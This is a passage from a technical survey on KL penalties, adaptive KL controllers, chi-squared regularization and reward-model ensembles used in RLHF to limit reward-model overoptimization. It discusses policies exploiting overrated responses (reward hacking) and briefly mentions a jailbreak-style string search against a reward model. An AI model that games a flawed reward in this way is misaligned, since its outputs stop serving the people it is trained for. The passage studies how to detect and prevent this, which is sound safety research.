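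They then used an existing method for finding jailbreaks to search for high-scoring strings. A policy that wrote the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Both tests suggest light tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings and the scores reflect the error only indirectly.

If reward models have light tails, errors independent of a response's true quality would rule out the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality, with the most overrated responses tending to be bad.

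### Rare responses and the chi-squared penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace such errors to missing data about responses that the reference model rarely writes. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the responses of a policy π is at most √C · ε, where

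C = Σ π(y)²/ρ(y)

is the coverage coefficient. C equals 1 for the reference model itself and grows when the policy favors responses that the data barely cover.

C can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 5%, the KL divergence is only 0.49 nats, but C is about 2,500, so the reward error could be 50 times as large as on the reference model's responses. In the two-response example, where training moved the policy from 50–50 to 90–10, the divergence was similar, at 0.37 nats, but C was only 1.64.

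The chi-squared divergence, χ² = C − 1, measures this danger directly. (Huang and colleagues use half this quantity.) The KL penalty on a response grows with log(π/ρ), while the chi-squared penalty grows with π/ρ, which increases much faster. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL-penalized optimum can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty lowers this limit to order 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

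Their algorithm, χPO, makes this change inside the DPO loss by replacing each log(π/ρ) with π/ρ + log(π/ρ). The logarithm stays because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation of the loss. Leaving out constants, they prove that the policy that minimizes the χPO loss falls short of any comparison policy's true reward by at most about

√C\* · ε + β C\* + ε²/β,

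where C\* is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient. The middle term is the cost of too strong a penalty, and the last is overoptimization from too weak a one. Comparison with the reference model, for which C\* = 1, shows that a suitable β keeps χPO from ending up much worse than where it started. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

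The theorem assumes a single β and an exact minimizer, so it does not cover changing β between training steps. It does support a smaller β for a larger dataset, because the best value is about ε/√C\* and ε² is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best value from data.

Their four-response example shows what the extra penalty can achieve. The reference model gives half its probability to a safe response with a true reward of 0.5 and 49% to a response with a true reward of 0. Two rare responses get 0.5% each, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with a true reward of 0. About 13% of datasets with 100 comparisons contain neither rare response, so the reward model may confuse the two. If it does, the exact optima are as follows:

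| Penalty | β | P(safe response) | P(overrated response) | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| KL | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| KL | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.75 |
| KL + χ² | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| KL + χ² | 0.065 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| KL + χ² | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

With a KL penalty alone, the true reward is at most 0.42. The combined penalty reaches 0.47 at about the same divergence, so in this example it raises the reward-KL frontier, which no choice of β for the KL penalty could do. In a slightly larger version of the example with n comparisons, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n under the combined penalty, but no faster than 1/log n under the best KL coefficient.

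The evidence from language models is weaker. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the summaries. At β = 0.05, χPO and DPO had win rates of 56.5% and 55.8% after one epoch, and 48.0% and 38.0% after four. At β = 0.005, DPO's win rate was 14.7% after one epoch and 0.5% after four, while χPO's stayed between 50% and 53%.

χPO is clearly less sensitive to β and to training time. But at the same β it also stayed much closer to the reference model, so part of its advantage comes from a stronger restraint. The best win rates in the comparison differed by less than their standard errors, and the results do not show whether χPO raised the frontier.

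### A guarantee for every checkpoint

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a bound that holds for any policy, however training produced it. They assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation c on the reference model's responses. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference model. The proxy then equals c times the true reward, plus √(1 − c²) times a remainder with unit variance that has no correlation with the true reward. Moving from the reference model to π can change the average of this remainder by at most √χ². Rearranging gives

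true gain ≥ (1/c) · [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²)].

The bound suggests subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. The multiplier is zero for a perfect proxy and grows as the proxy's correlation with the true reward weakens.

We can check the bound on the earlier example, where response C had a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −2, and the correlation is 0.87. At β = 1, χ² is 0.44, and the bound guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.08 in its original units. It actually rises by 0.10. At β = 0.5, χ² is 40, and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.14, close to the actual loss of 0.13. Between these two settings, the KL divergence rises only from 0.10 to 1.20 nats.

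Since the bound applies to each checkpoint, it could in principle guide a schedule that strengthens the penalty when χ² starts to grow faster than the proxy gain justifies. But c is hard to estimate. In this example, a sample that didn't include C would give an estimated correlation of exactly 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward. The reference model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16. The KL penalty reached 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, each with its best coefficient. Both penalties clearly beat training without one, but the difference between them is too small to show which is better, since the standard deviation across the KL runs was 0.27.

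In tasks with many steps, it mattered more whether the KL penalty compared the policies' actions alone or the distributions of states and actions they reach. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that changed each dose slightly could still drive a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on actions left the true reward at −73.4 thousand, slightly below the reference policy's −72.6 thousand. A KL penalty on the state and action distributions raised it to −48.9 thousand. The two penalties are equivalent for single responses from a language model, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

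### Caution built into direct preference optimization

Another way to handle the same uncertainty is to be pessimistic about the reward where the preference data don't determine it. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) chooses the policy that does best against an adversarial reward function. This function must still fit the preference data reasonably well, but it is chosen to give the policy a low score relative to a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the dataset. As a result, the policy benefits from a high reward only if the data support it.

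This two-sided problem looks impractical, but under certain conditions the order of the two optimizations can be swapped. The inner problem then has the familiar closed-form solution, and the objective reduces to the DPO loss plus

−ηβ E[log π(y)],

averaged over the baseline's responses, where η sets the weight. The extra term is an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's shortfall against any well-covered policy shrinks like 1/√N for N comparisons, with β itself set to 1/√N.

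To see why the supervised term helps, suppose a dataset has three responses and a single label, which prefers the first response to the second. DPO reaches its minimum loss by giving the second response zero probability, however it divides the rest between the first and the third. It may therefore put half its probability on a third response that is terrible. The supervised term rewards probability on the first response, so this split no longer minimizes the loss. For any one pair, changing β only rescales DPO's gradient, whereas the supervised term changes the gradient's direction, so a schedule for β alone cannot reproduce this effect.

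Swapping the optimizations requires a condition on the set of possible reward functions. The condition holds if the set is convex, but neural networks generally do not form a convex set. Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without this condition. In the larger version of their four-response example, DPO with the supervised term does as badly as DPO alone, whatever the weight on the term. The proof therefore does not cover the models people train, though the supervised loss may still help in practice. Like the χPO bound, the guarantee applies to an exact minimizer, not to the policies reached during training.

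Both methods also require some knowledge of where the responses in the dataset came from. χPO assumes that the reference model generated them, and the supervised method needs a baseline that the data cover well. Many datasets violate χPO's assumption. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from a range of models, including GPT-4.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with an algorithm called PEPO. PEPO splits the preference data into several parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. It then generates each response with probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns it, after adjusting the policies' probabilities to a common scale. If the policies disagree about a response because the data barely cover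 it, the response becomes unlikely.

Their theorem holds for any β and depends on coverage of only the comparison policy. However, it bounds the shortfall in true reward minus the KL penalty, so at a large β it guarantees little beyond staying near the reference model. It also treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a table, and the bound grows with the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Like the other DPO results, it applies to the exact solution and gives no reason to vary β during training.

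In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and leveled off once the ensemble was large enough. With each method at its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on a Llama model, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with the supervised term. On a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. PEPO's lead is therefore unlikely to have come only from a better stopping point. Barla and colleagues used an approximation that combines the policies token by token, because exact sampling was slower. They leave open whether any DPO-like method can give the same guarantee for neural networks when the source of the data is unknown.

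## Controllers and schedules that change the KL coefficient during training

The guarantees for χPO and similar methods assume a single value of β, and developers rarely know in advance what divergence a given value will produce. With a controller, the developer instead picks a KL target, and the controller adjusts β to reach it. After each batch, the training code estimates the policy's divergence, and the controller raises β if the divergence is above the target and lowers it if it is below. A preset schedule also changes β during training, but ignores the measured divergence.

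### Estimating the divergence

For a response that the policy has generated, write x = log(π(y)/ρ(y)). Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described ways to estimate the divergence from such samples, and practitioners now choose between three:

k1 = x

k2 = x²/2

k3 = exp(−x) − 1 + x.

k1 is the plain difference in log-probabilities, and k3 is the estimator from *DeepSeekMath*. k3 equals k1 plus exp(−x) − 1, which averages zero over the policy's own responses, so both have the right average. The average of k2 is slightly wrong.

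The table applies all three to the two-response example, in which the reference model gives each response 50%.

| Estimator | Policy 55–45: average | Standard deviation | Policy 90–10: average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0050 | 0.100 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.0050 | 0.0007 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

When the policy is close to the reference model, k3 is far more precise than k1. Estimating the 55–45 policy's divergence with a standard error of 10% takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and two with k3. For the 90–10 policy, k3 has no advantage, and both estimators need more than 300 samples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3's variance can be infinite when the policy has nearly stopped producing text to which the reference model still gives high probability.

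*Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating RLHF, replaces negative KL estimates with zero, which reduces variance but introduces bias. Replacing each negative k1 sample with zero would raise the estimate for the 90–10 policy from 0.37 to 0.53 and make the estimate for the 55–45 policy ten times too high. A controller using these estimates would hold the policy much closer to the reference model than the developer intended.

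Another way to estimate the KL divergence is to average over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token, but this takes a lot of memory. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which reduces sampling noise by replacing part of the random estimate with an exact average.

The effect of a KL target also depends on response length. A response's divergence is the sum of contributions from its tokens, so 6 nats averages 0.25 nats per token over a 24-token continuation but only 0.012 over 500 tokens. If responses get longer during training, a controller with a target for the whole response has to keep each token closer to the reference model. A per-token target lets the total divergence grow in proportion to length, which makes it a poor guard against a reward model that overrates long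 answers.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still make a useless penalty, because training uses the penalty's gradient, not its value. Liu, Liu and colleagues compared the gradients from different placements of the penalty. The gradient of the KL divergence is the average of x∇log π(y) over the policy's responses. PPO gets this gradient by subtracting βk1 from the reward and treating that term as a constant during differentiation.

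If a programmer instead adds βk1 to the loss and differentiates it directly, the gradient is the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero because the policy's probabilities sum to one. The term therefore adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference model. Liu and colleagues confirmed this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO and β = 0.5. The runs with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from runs with no penalty. A controller would make this bug worse, because it would keep raising β whenever the divergence was above the target, and so add more noise.

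k2 works well in the loss even though its average is biased. The derivative of x²/2 is x times the derivative of x, so k2 in the loss gives the same average gradient as k1 in the reward.

GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which replaces the factor x in the gradient with 1 − ρ(y)/π(y). The two factors are nearly equal when π and ρ are close. But if the policy makes a response 100 times as likely as the reference model does, x is 4.6 and GRPO's factor is only 0.99. If the policy makes it 100 times less likely, x is −4.6 and GRPO's factor is −99. In the mathematics experiment, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference model than k3 did at the same β, and its rewards varied less. The comparison does not show which gives better responses at equal divergence.

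The k3 loss in fact has a different optimum. As *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* explains, its gradient is that of the KL divergence averaged over the *reference model's* responses. For one prompt, and leaving aside GRPO's rescaling of advantages, the optimal policy is then

π(y) = βρ(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is larger than every reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier three-response example, where the proxy overrates the rare response C, the highest true reward that this policy reaches at any β is 0.12, compared with 0.20 for the usual optimum q. This penalty charges nothing directly for making C more likely. The only cost comes from taking probability away from the other responses. Changing the form of the penalty can therefore move the reward-KL frontier, in this case downward.

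Two further errors affect penalties in the loss. First, many implementations sum a separate divergence for each token, which ignores how changing an early token alters the contexts of later ones. PPO's placement of the penalty accounts for this effect because each token's penalty enters the advantages of earlier tokens. The second error arises when training takes several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the samples come from an older policy, so each needs a weight of π/π_old. PPO's objective already includes this weight, but Liu, Liu and colleagues found that implementations with the penalty in the loss usually omit it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each form of the penalty needs.

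### PPO's doubling and halving rule

The 2017 PPO paper already included a controller for the KL coefficient, though it limits the size of each update and not the distance from a fixed reference model. Schulman and colleagues wanted an adjustable coefficient because no single value worked well across problems, or even throughout one training run. After each update, their rule measures d, the average KL divergence of the new policy from the previous one, and compares it with a target:

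- if d is less than the target divided by 1.5, halve β;
- if d is more than 1.5 times the target, double β.

Between these limits β stays the same. Schulman and colleagues chose 1.5 and 2 by trial and found that results were not very sensitive to them. The initial β hardly mattered either, because ten doublings or halvings are enough to correct a coefficient that is off by a factor of 1,000.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (Schulman et al., 2017) compared fixed and adaptive KL coefficients on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. Scores were scaled on each task from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result. Fixed coefficients of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 scored 0.62, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69. Adaptive coefficients with targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 nats scored 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71. The best adaptive setting led the best fixed one by only 0.02, and the paper reports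 no error bars. The target was not clearly easier to choose than the coefficient, since scores varied by 0.06 over a tenfold range of targets and by 0.03 over the tenfold range of coefficients from 1 to 10.

PPO's clipped objective did better than either, with a score of 0.82, and became the standard choice. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that clipping has exactly the same gradient as a KL term whose coefficient varies from sample to sample. The coefficient is zero until a sample's probability moves past the clipping limit in the direction its advantage favors, and then takes whatever value cancels the gradient. On five simulated robotics tasks, the two versions produced indistinguishable training curves. The equivalence is mainly algebraic, because the coefficient is negative for samples with a positive advantage, so for those samples the KL term is not a penalty in the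 ordinary sense.

### A controller for distance from the reference model

Ziegler and colleagues applied feedback to the divergence from the reference model. Their motive was practical: runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. Their controller computes a relative error,

e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2),

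and then updates the coefficient:

β ← β(1 + 0.1e).

Suppose the target KL divergence is 6 nats and the measured value is 9. The relative error is 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate β takes 35 updates to double, while PPO's 2017 rule would double it in one.

Because the controller adjusts β slowly, noise in the KL estimate has little effect on it. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024 responses for their style tasks. If the KL estimate for a single response has a standard deviation of 5 nats, the batch average has a standard error of 0.16 nats. With a target of 6 nats, an error of that size changes β by only 0.3%. With batches of 32 responses, the typical change would be about 1.5%.

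The disadvantage is that the controller reacts slowly. Training starts with no divergence from the reference model, so the controller lowers β by 2% per update until the divergence reaches 4.8 nats, and by smaller steps until it reaches 6. If the first stage takes 100 updates, β falls to 13% of its initial value. The penalty is then too weak to stop the policy at the target, and β needs about another 100 updates to recover. Runs in the style of Ziegler and colleagues lasted about 2,000 batches, which left plenty of time for β to recover. In a run of 100 updates, the controller could raise β by a factor of about seven at most.

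The policy also takes time to respond to a new β, and the two delays can make the divergence oscillate. Suppose the policy needs about 50 updates to adjust, and doubling β eventually cuts the divergence to a quarter, as it does when proxy rewards under the reference model are normally distributed. For small errors, a linear approximation then predicts one oscillation around the target every 100 updates, each about a third as large as the last. If the policy adjusts more slowly, the oscillations last longer. A gain larger than 0.1 would bring the divergence to the target sooner at first, but it would then oscillate more times before settling.

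### Library versions and PID control

Software libraries usually replace the constant 0.1 with n/H, where n is the number of responses since the last change to β and H is a setting called the horizon. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* takes an initial coefficient, a target and a horizon. With H = 10,000 and batches of 1,000, n/H equals Ziegler and colleagues' 0.1. Dividing by the horizon makes β's rate of change depend on the number of responses instead of the number of batches. At this horizon and the maximum rate, β doubles after about 35,000 responses, whether they arrive in batches of 64 or 1,000.

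RL4LMs, an open-source library for training text generators with reinforcement learning, keeps the original gain of 0.1 and holds β constant if the user sets no target. A short test in its source code gives the controller a measured divergence of −0.2 nats, which is possible because a k1 estimate can be negative even though the true divergence can't. The clip prevents any one such estimate from cutting β by more than 2%.

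Ziegler and colleagues called their method a "log-space proportional controller". Each step changes log β in proportion to the current error, so log β depends on the sum of all past errors, which engineers would call integral control. This removes a persistent error, because β keeps changing until the divergence reaches the target, but it also causes overshoot. When the divergence first reaches the target, β still reflects the earlier updates, when the divergence was too low.

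A PID controller adds two terms to the integral. The proportional term responds immediately to the current error and is zero when the error is zero. The derivative term responds to the error's rate of change, so it can raise β while the divergence is still below the target but climbing quickly. In the simple model above, a proportional term that raises β by 10% when the divergence is 10% too high makes the oscillations die out three times as fast. The derivative term amplifies measurement noise, so it usually needs smoothed estimates. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, traces the use of full PID controllers for penalty coefficients to 2020 work by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel on reinforcement learning with safety constraints.

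*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images and videos with tools such as zooming and object tracking. A PID controller adjusts the KL coefficient during GRPO-style training to keep the average divergence near 0.15 nats per token. In a later phase, the model keeps learning at test time without labels, and the penalty is meant to keep its divergence from a slowly moving average of the policy between 0.10 and 0.20 nats. When Zhou removed the safety controls in that phase, the divergence rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. This is evidence that the model needed some restraint, but not that a controller beats a well-chosen fixed coefficient.

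### Why a KL target selects a point on the same curve

At the exact optimum of the penalized objective, each reachable KL target corresponds to one value of β. To see this, let s = 1/β, so that the optimal policy q is proportional to ρ exp(sr). Its divergence from the reference model is

KL(q, ρ) = s E[r] − log Z,

with the average taken under q. Differentiating log Z with respect to s gives E[r], and differentiating E[r] gives the variance of r under q. The two E[r] terms cancel, leaving

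d KL/ds = s Var(r).

This is positive whenever the proxy reward varies between responses, so the divergence always rises as β falls, and each β gives a different divergence. The same holds for the average divergence over many prompts if they share one β.

In the two-response example with rewards 1 and 0, a target of 0.2 nats corresponds to β = 0.70. A target of 1 nat is unreachable because the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so a controller would keep lowering β toward zero. In the three-response example, a target of 0.21 nats leads to β = 0.8 and a true reward of 0.20, while a target of 1.20 nats leads to β = 0.5 and a true reward of −0.04. Every target gives a result that a fixed coefficient could also have produced. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same point in terms of constraints, stating that penalizing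 KL divergence is equivalent to maximizing the same flawed proxy subject to a limit on the divergence.

A controller can still improve the average result by bringing runs to the chosen KL more reliably. Suppose gold reward follows the PPO scaling law with a/b = 3, so that it peaks at 55 nats. If half of the runs with a fixed coefficient end at 27 nats and the other half at 109, their average gold reward is 6% below the peak. A controller that brought every run to 55 nats would recover that 6% without raising the gold reward achievable at a given KL.

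A KL target also transfers between reward models better than a coefficient does. If a developer doubles every reward, a fixed β becomes half as strong relative to the reward, whereas a controller doubles β and returns to the same policy. A target may also transfer between policy sizes, since the two policies that Gao and colleagues compared peaked at nearly the same divergence. But the developer still has to find a good target for each reward model.

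### How finite training could differ

Real training runs stop before they reach the exact optimum, so the path could matter in principle. In the simplified model of training from the earlier discussion of early stopping, it doesn't. Add the reference penalty to that model, so that each update maximizes expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model and minus 1/η times the divergence from the previous policy. If the current policy is proportional to ρ exp(cr), the next one has the same form, with

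c ← (c + η)/(1 + ηβ).

Training starts with c = 0, so the policy stays on the curve of policies proportional to ρ exp(cr) under any controller or schedule, which can only change how fast c moves or reverse its direction. An adaptive β can therefore raise the frontier only through something this model leaves out, such as a different optimizer, sampling noise, the way a neural network generalizes between responses, or a change in the reward or reference model during training.

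*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) plots reward against KL divergence during training. Under ordinary RLHF, the divergence rose too far and then fell as training converged, so the policy passed through the same divergence twice, with different rewards. A rule that stops training when the divergence first reaches a KL target could therefore end such a run before the policy returns to that divergence with a higher reward. The paper's method, which divides the reward among a response's tokens, reached a higher reward than ordinary RLHF at almost every divergence. The plots show the same reward that training optimized, so the gain could include overoptimization.

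How long a policy trains at a target divergence could also affect its true reward, sometimes for the worse. In the three-response example, when a policy trained by plain gradient ascent first reaches 0.21 nats, its true reward is above the converged optimum's 0.20. If a controller then holds the divergence there while training continues, the policy shifts probability toward the overrated response C, which raises its proxy reward but lowers its true reward. The KL plot would stay flat throughout, so a steady divergence shows that the controller is working, but the responses could still be getting worse.

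### Preset schedules

A schedule avoids the lag and noise of a feedback loop, but it can't correct a run that drifts further than expected. One schedule divides β by the training round number. Researchers have compared it mainly with resetting the reference model. Other schedules lower or raise β smoothly over a run.

Some schedules adjust the size of each update instead of β. *LoGRA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method for training language models with less memory. Before each update, the code estimates how much the update would change the model's next-token predictions. For small updates, the KL divergence between the old and new policies grows with the square of the step size. If the full update has a predicted divergence of Q and the budget is δ, the code multiplies the update by √(δ/Q), up to a maximum multiplier. It therefore halves an update whose predicted divergence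 is four times the budget.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested four settings on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics, running each setting twice. The table gives accuracy on 500 test problems, averaged over steps 700 to 800.

| Control on each update | Budget (nats per token) | Accuracy | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed update size, no KL control | none | 70.3% | 774 |
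| Large constant budget | 0.0015 | 63.4% | 976 |
| Small constant budget | 0.00015 | 71.0% | 858 |
| Annealed budget | 0.0002 falling to 0.00002 | 71.5% | 832 |

The large budget clearly hurt accuracy, but the other three settings differ by little more than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues caution that the run without KL control was also stable, and that they collected the annealed runs separately, with a different initial budget. They do not claim that annealing alone explains the gain.

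The annealed budget was also very similar to the small constant one. It followed a cosine curve over 1,500 steps, but the comparison ends at step 800. If the curve began at the first step, the budget had fallen only to about 0.0001 by then and had averaged 0.00016, almost the same as the constant 0.00015. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about the choice of budget but very little about the effect of lowering it during training.

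A budget per update does not limit the total divergence from the reference model. If 800 updates of 0.00015 nats pointed in unrelated directions, their total would be about 0.12 nats per token. If they all pointed in the same direction, the total would be 800 times larger, because KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, although this approximation would break down long before that. The experiment also had no learned reward model to overoptimize, because its rewards came from checking answers.

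### Direct evidence and current practice

There is very little evidence on whether a controller reaches more gold reward than a fixed coefficient. A direct test would train policies against the same proxy with several fixed coefficients and several KL targets, and compare their gold rewards at equal divergence over many seeds. No such test seems to be well known. The closest experiment is Gao and colleagues' sweep of fixed coefficients, in which gold reward depended only on the divergence, not on β. If that holds for every constant β, it probably also holds when β changes during a run, but they did not test this.

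The robotics experiments in the PPO paper compared fixed and adaptive coefficients on true reward, but training optimized that same reward, so overoptimization could not occur. The penalty also measured distance from the previous policy. Ziegler and colleagues used their controller mostly to make runs comparable and did not present it as a way to get better responses.

Other papers include an adaptive penalty as one part of a larger method. In *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on scientific argumentation, using GRPO and adjusting β in response to the measured divergence. They credit the adaptive penalty with preventing reward hacking while keeping responses diverse. But their main analysis of the reinforcement learning stage varies the reward components, so it can't separate the effect of adapting β from the effect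 of having a penalty at all.

Developers have largely gone back to constant coefficients. According to Lambert, TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, still included the Ziegler controller in version 0.11.4 but dropped it in a later rewrite. PyTorch still documents its version of the controller. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, uses a constant β of 0.05 and puts the penalty in the loss, and many recipes for reasoning models set β to zero. Lambert attributes the KL penalty's smaller role to the growing use of rewards that a program can check, which are much harder to overoptimize than a learned reward model.

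## Adjusting the penalty by signs that the reward model is failing

A controller can hold the KL divergence at its target while the policy shifts toward responses that the reward model overrates. Some methods therefore track more direct signs of this failure, such as the proxy score, disagreement between reward models, or undesirable patterns that become more common in the responses. Most of these methods subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient times the measured signal. A few adjust the coefficient during training, while the rest keep it fixed, so the penalty grows only when the signal does.

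### Targets for the proxy score

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation. They used two proxy rewards: METEOR, which measures how closely the wording of the model's reply matches a reference reply, and a classifier that checks whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking a question. The average of six other text metrics stood in for true reward. They chose these metrics because optimizing either proxy too far would lower them, not to model human preferences.

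To find where raising each proxy score stops improving the evaluation score, they ran PPO on one proxy at a time with no KL penalty and plotted the evaluation score against the proxy score. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the proxy score at this peak the "proxy point". They also fitted a surface to the evaluation score as a function of both proxies, because the two are correlated. The surface's maximum gave targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the peaks found separately and worked better in training.

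The second stage keeps the policy as close as possible to the initial model while requiring each proxy score to reach its target θ. Each requirement has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the score is below target and falls while it is above. In the most successful version, ξ-PPO, the weight on a proxy is w = tanh(ξ), which lies between −1 and 1, and the weight on the KL penalty is 2 minus the sum of the two proxy weights. If v is the measured proxy score, an update with a step size of 5 is

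ξ ← ξ + 5(θ − v)(1 − w²).

Suppose the intent score is 0.44, its target is 0.48 and ξ is 0.5, so that w is 0.46. The update adds 5 × 0.04 × 0.79 = 0.16 to ξ, which raises w to 0.58. If METEOR's weight is 0.30, the KL weight falls from 1.24 to 1.12. The ratio of the KL weight to the intent weight, which acts like β, drops from 2.7 to 1.9. If the intent score were 0.52 instead, the update would lower w to 0.33. A weight can also become negative, and training then pushes that proxy score down.

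This coefficient does adapt, and so did the one in the baseline, which was ordinary PPO with fixed weights on the two proxies and Ziegler and colleagues' controller holding the divergence at 0.5 nats. ξ-PPO reached a higher evaluation score over five seeds, and its score was more stable in runs three times as long. A variant called μ-PPO, which requires the proxy scores to at least reach their targets, did slightly worse by the end. Setting the targets 10% too low made the evaluation score level off early, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization.

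With a single reward model, this method can't raise the frontier at the exact optimum, because minimizing KL divergence subject to a target for the average proxy reward gives the familiar policy q, with β equal to one over the multiplier. In the earlier three-response example, a proxy target of 0.37 and a KL target of 0.21 nats both give β = 0.8 and a true reward of 0.20. Dai and colleagues used this single-reward version as a baseline.

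With two reward models, the optimum is proportional to ρ exp(μ₁r₁ + μ₂r₂), so changing the ratio of the multipliers changes the direction in which the policy moves. A better ratio can raise the frontier. But fixed weights with the same ratio would have the same optimum, so the multipliers are mainly a way to search for good weights. Moskovitz and colleagues gave ordinary PPO ten runs to tune its weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. But they plotted evaluation scores against training steps rather than divergence, so a poorly chosen KL target could explain part of the gap.

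The proxy score is useful as a warning only because earlier runs have shown the value at which the evaluation score starts to fall, and that value may change with the training method. In Gao and colleagues' setting, a KL penalty raises the proxy score at a given divergence but not the evaluation score, so a proxy-score target measured without a penalty would hold a penalized run short of its peak evaluation score.

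The search also takes a lot of compute. Each run took 8 to 10 hours on one A100 GPU, so ten preliminary runs took 80 to 100 GPU-hours. Moskovitz and colleagues cut this to a single run of about 20 hours by adjusting the targets during training. Their program trains toward one pair of targets, measures the evaluation score, and uses the Nelder–Mead algorithm to replace the worst pair found so far with a more promising one. This version responds directly to true reward but needs repeated access to it. The range of reachable targets was also small, so the search may have started near a good pair by luck.

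### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

Reward uncertainty could give a warning without any new labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score. They compared three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r₅ of a response: the mean, the minimum, and

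mean(r) − λ · variance(r).

λ is fixed, so this penalty adapts only through the variance. In the three-response example, suppose that the five models agree on A and B but give the overrated response C scores of −1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The mean is 3, so averaging changes nothing. The variance is 6.8, and with λ = 0.5 the penalized reward for C is 3 − 3.4 = −0.4. At a divergence of 0.21 nats, the true reward of the optimal policy rises from 0.20 to 0.33, about as high as training on the true reward would reach. A penalty of this kind can therefore raise the frontier, because it changes which responses the policy favors.

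Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between labelers. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Under PPO without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or a variance penalty only reduced overoptimization. Adding a small KL penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it over 3,000 steps, with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required β = 0.2, which resulted in much lower gold reward.

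A stronger KL penalty on a single reward model didn't match the ensemble, which is good evidence that the ensemble did more than change the stopping point. The result is only rough evidence about the frontier, because Coste and colleagues measured divergence with the k2 estimator, which can be badly biased when the policy is far from the initial model.

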